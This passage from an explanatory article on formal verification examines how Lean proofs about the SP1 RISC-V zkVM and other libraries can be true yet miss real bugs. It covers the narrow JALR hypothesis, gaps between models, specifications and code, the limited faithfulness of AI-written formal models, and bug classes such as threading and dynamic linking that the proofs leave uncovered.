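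The Lean theorem about JALR was nevertheless true, because it had this hypothesis:

(*r* + *c*) mod 4 = 0

Any sum that satisfies the hypothesis is even, so its last binary digit is already zero and the missing step makes no difference. The theorem therefore did not cover any input that triggers the bug. According to a comment in the code, the hypothesis was unproved and left for a later version.

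The project also aimed to prove only one of two directions:

- Soundness: if SP1's equations accept a step, the step is correct.
- Completeness: if a step is correct, SP1's equations accept it.

The JALR bug violates completeness. An attacker might use it to stop SP1 from certifying a legitimate program, but not to obtain a certificate for a false result. Compilers almost never produce such jumps, so the practical effect was probably small. Succinct acknowledged the bug and fixed it in version 6.1.0.

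After this discovery, Alex Hicks used an AI agent to compare every theorem and its hypotheses with the RISC-V specification. Together, the two reviews reduced the number of instructions with complete and correct proofs from 62 to 51.

| Instructions | Announced | Complete and correct | Problems with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem has contradictory hypotheses |
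| Control flow | 10 | 7 | JALR's hypothesis is too narrow, and two instructions have no theorem |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six theorems rest on unfinished lemmas, and one instruction has no theorem |

A copying mistake made the contradictory theorem require the same number to be both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof. With the mistake corrected, the intended theorem is easy to prove, so the instruction was correct. Four of the six unfinished theorems compared loads of two or four bytes with the specification for loading one byte, so finishing them would have proved the wrong thing.

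Gunton credits Succinct with listing many of its assumptions openly, but still finds significant misleading statements in the announcement. The October project is less exposed to copying mistakes in individual theorems, because its pipeline generated all the statements automatically. But a mistake in the shared model of RISC-V or Linux could affect all 239.

### Why a bug is easier to trust than a theorem

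Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the company Runtime Verification, have a general account of such failures. Let *P* be the real program, *M* the formal model of it, and *S* the formal specification. To conclude that *P* does what people want, we need three things:

1. *M* satisfies *S*.
2. *P* behaves like *M*.
3. *S* captures what people want.

A proof checker establishes only the first. The JSON encoder's copy failed the second, and SP1's theorems about loading data failed the third.

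Tolmach and Klaus cite tests in which AI models wrote formal models of existing systems. When researchers asked Claude to model how etcd, a database, keeps its servers in agreement, it returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which had little to do with etcd's code. Leading AI models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real code. Specifications have a similar problem. One agent's Lean statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original mathematics only 60.5% of the time.

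A post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, prompted Tolmach and Klaus's article. Cherny had used a couple of short prompts to ask Opus 5.5 to formalise a software toolkit, and got 16 sets of proposed fixes. Some readers concluded that verification had become easy, while others doubted that the proofs meant anything. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and call this an excellent way to find them, but they deny that it shows the rest of the code is correct.

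That seems right, because a proof and a bug report need different evidence. Keles describes a proof as a claim about all inputs and a bug report as a claim that a failing input exists. If a model is wrong, a suspected bug may be a false alarm, but running the real program on the suspect input will usually reveal that. No single run can reveal that a theorem about all inputs rests on a bad model. The bugs from the October project could therefore be real even if the processor model had a serious mistake, provided someone reproduced them on the actual libraries.

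The October project does fairly well on the second condition. It generated its statements mechanically from compiled code, the kind of link Tolmach and Klaus recommend. Keles still regards the trusted part as "huge", because it includes the models of the processor and Linux.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's verification of the library behind the Signal messaging app. DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model. Experts could review those 26,000 lines, but it would be a lot of work, and a single wrong line might undermine a theorem.

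### Bugs that the library proofs can't exclude

Proofs about a whole compiled program close one of the gaps above. The October theorems would cover a fault like the one in Lean's runtime, because a static binary also contains the runtime code. The archive parser's crash would also count as a failure if an entry point reached that code. Several other classes of bug remain possible in all 123 libraries.

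Threading faults are the clearest case, because the model has only one thread. If two threads each take ten steps, the steps can occur in 184,756 orders, and a bug may appear in only a few of them. That is roughly what happened with Monad's parallel-execution bug, which crashed one node and left the others running. The omission is serious because servers often call libraries such as OpenSSL from many threads at once. Proofs about parallel code are possible, but they need a different model. Category Labs has proved that an earlier, simplified version of Monad's parallel code gives the same result as running transactions in sequence.

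Dynamic linking is another gap. Most Linux programs load shared libraries when they start and use whichever version is on the machine, so a verified parser might call an older copy of zlib that lacks a fix, or one built with different options. Leip describes what Zellic believes is the first published proof covering a whole Linux process on 64-bit x86, but the program it covers is also statically linked.

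The theorems also don't carry over to other processors. Suppose a program reserves 128 bytes of memory for each byte of input. A 32 MiB file then needs 2³² bytes, which wraps round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic but not in 64-bit arithmetic. When source code breaks the rules of C++, as in Monad's array bug, one compiler may also produce a harmless program and another a faulty one. A proof about the harmless RISC-V binary would be valid, but the x86 version could still go wrong. Google DeepMind's Signal proofs are about 64-bit Arm code, which most phones run, so separate proofs for each common processor are at least becoming feasible.

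The proofs also can't rule out bugs in code that no entry point reaches. Unverified code can be the first to handle an untrusted file, as lean-zip's archive parser was. An application may likewise call an unverified function in one of the 123 libraries before it calls a verified one.

The broadest class is wrong results without a crash, which includes most of the logic bugs that Anthropic studied in December. For example, a decoder might fail to fill part of an image and output whatever that memory held before, perhaps including a password. AddressSanitizer doesn't detect reads of memory that the program owns but hasn't filled, so the program would end normally and the theorem would hold. The theorem also sets no time limit, so it would hold for a decoder that takes a week to finish a small file.

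Ruling out such bugs takes a theorem about what the program should do. OpenNET reports one such theorem, which proves that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows its published standard. The Signal proofs also cover properties of this kind, such as the secrecy of past messages after an attacker steals a key.
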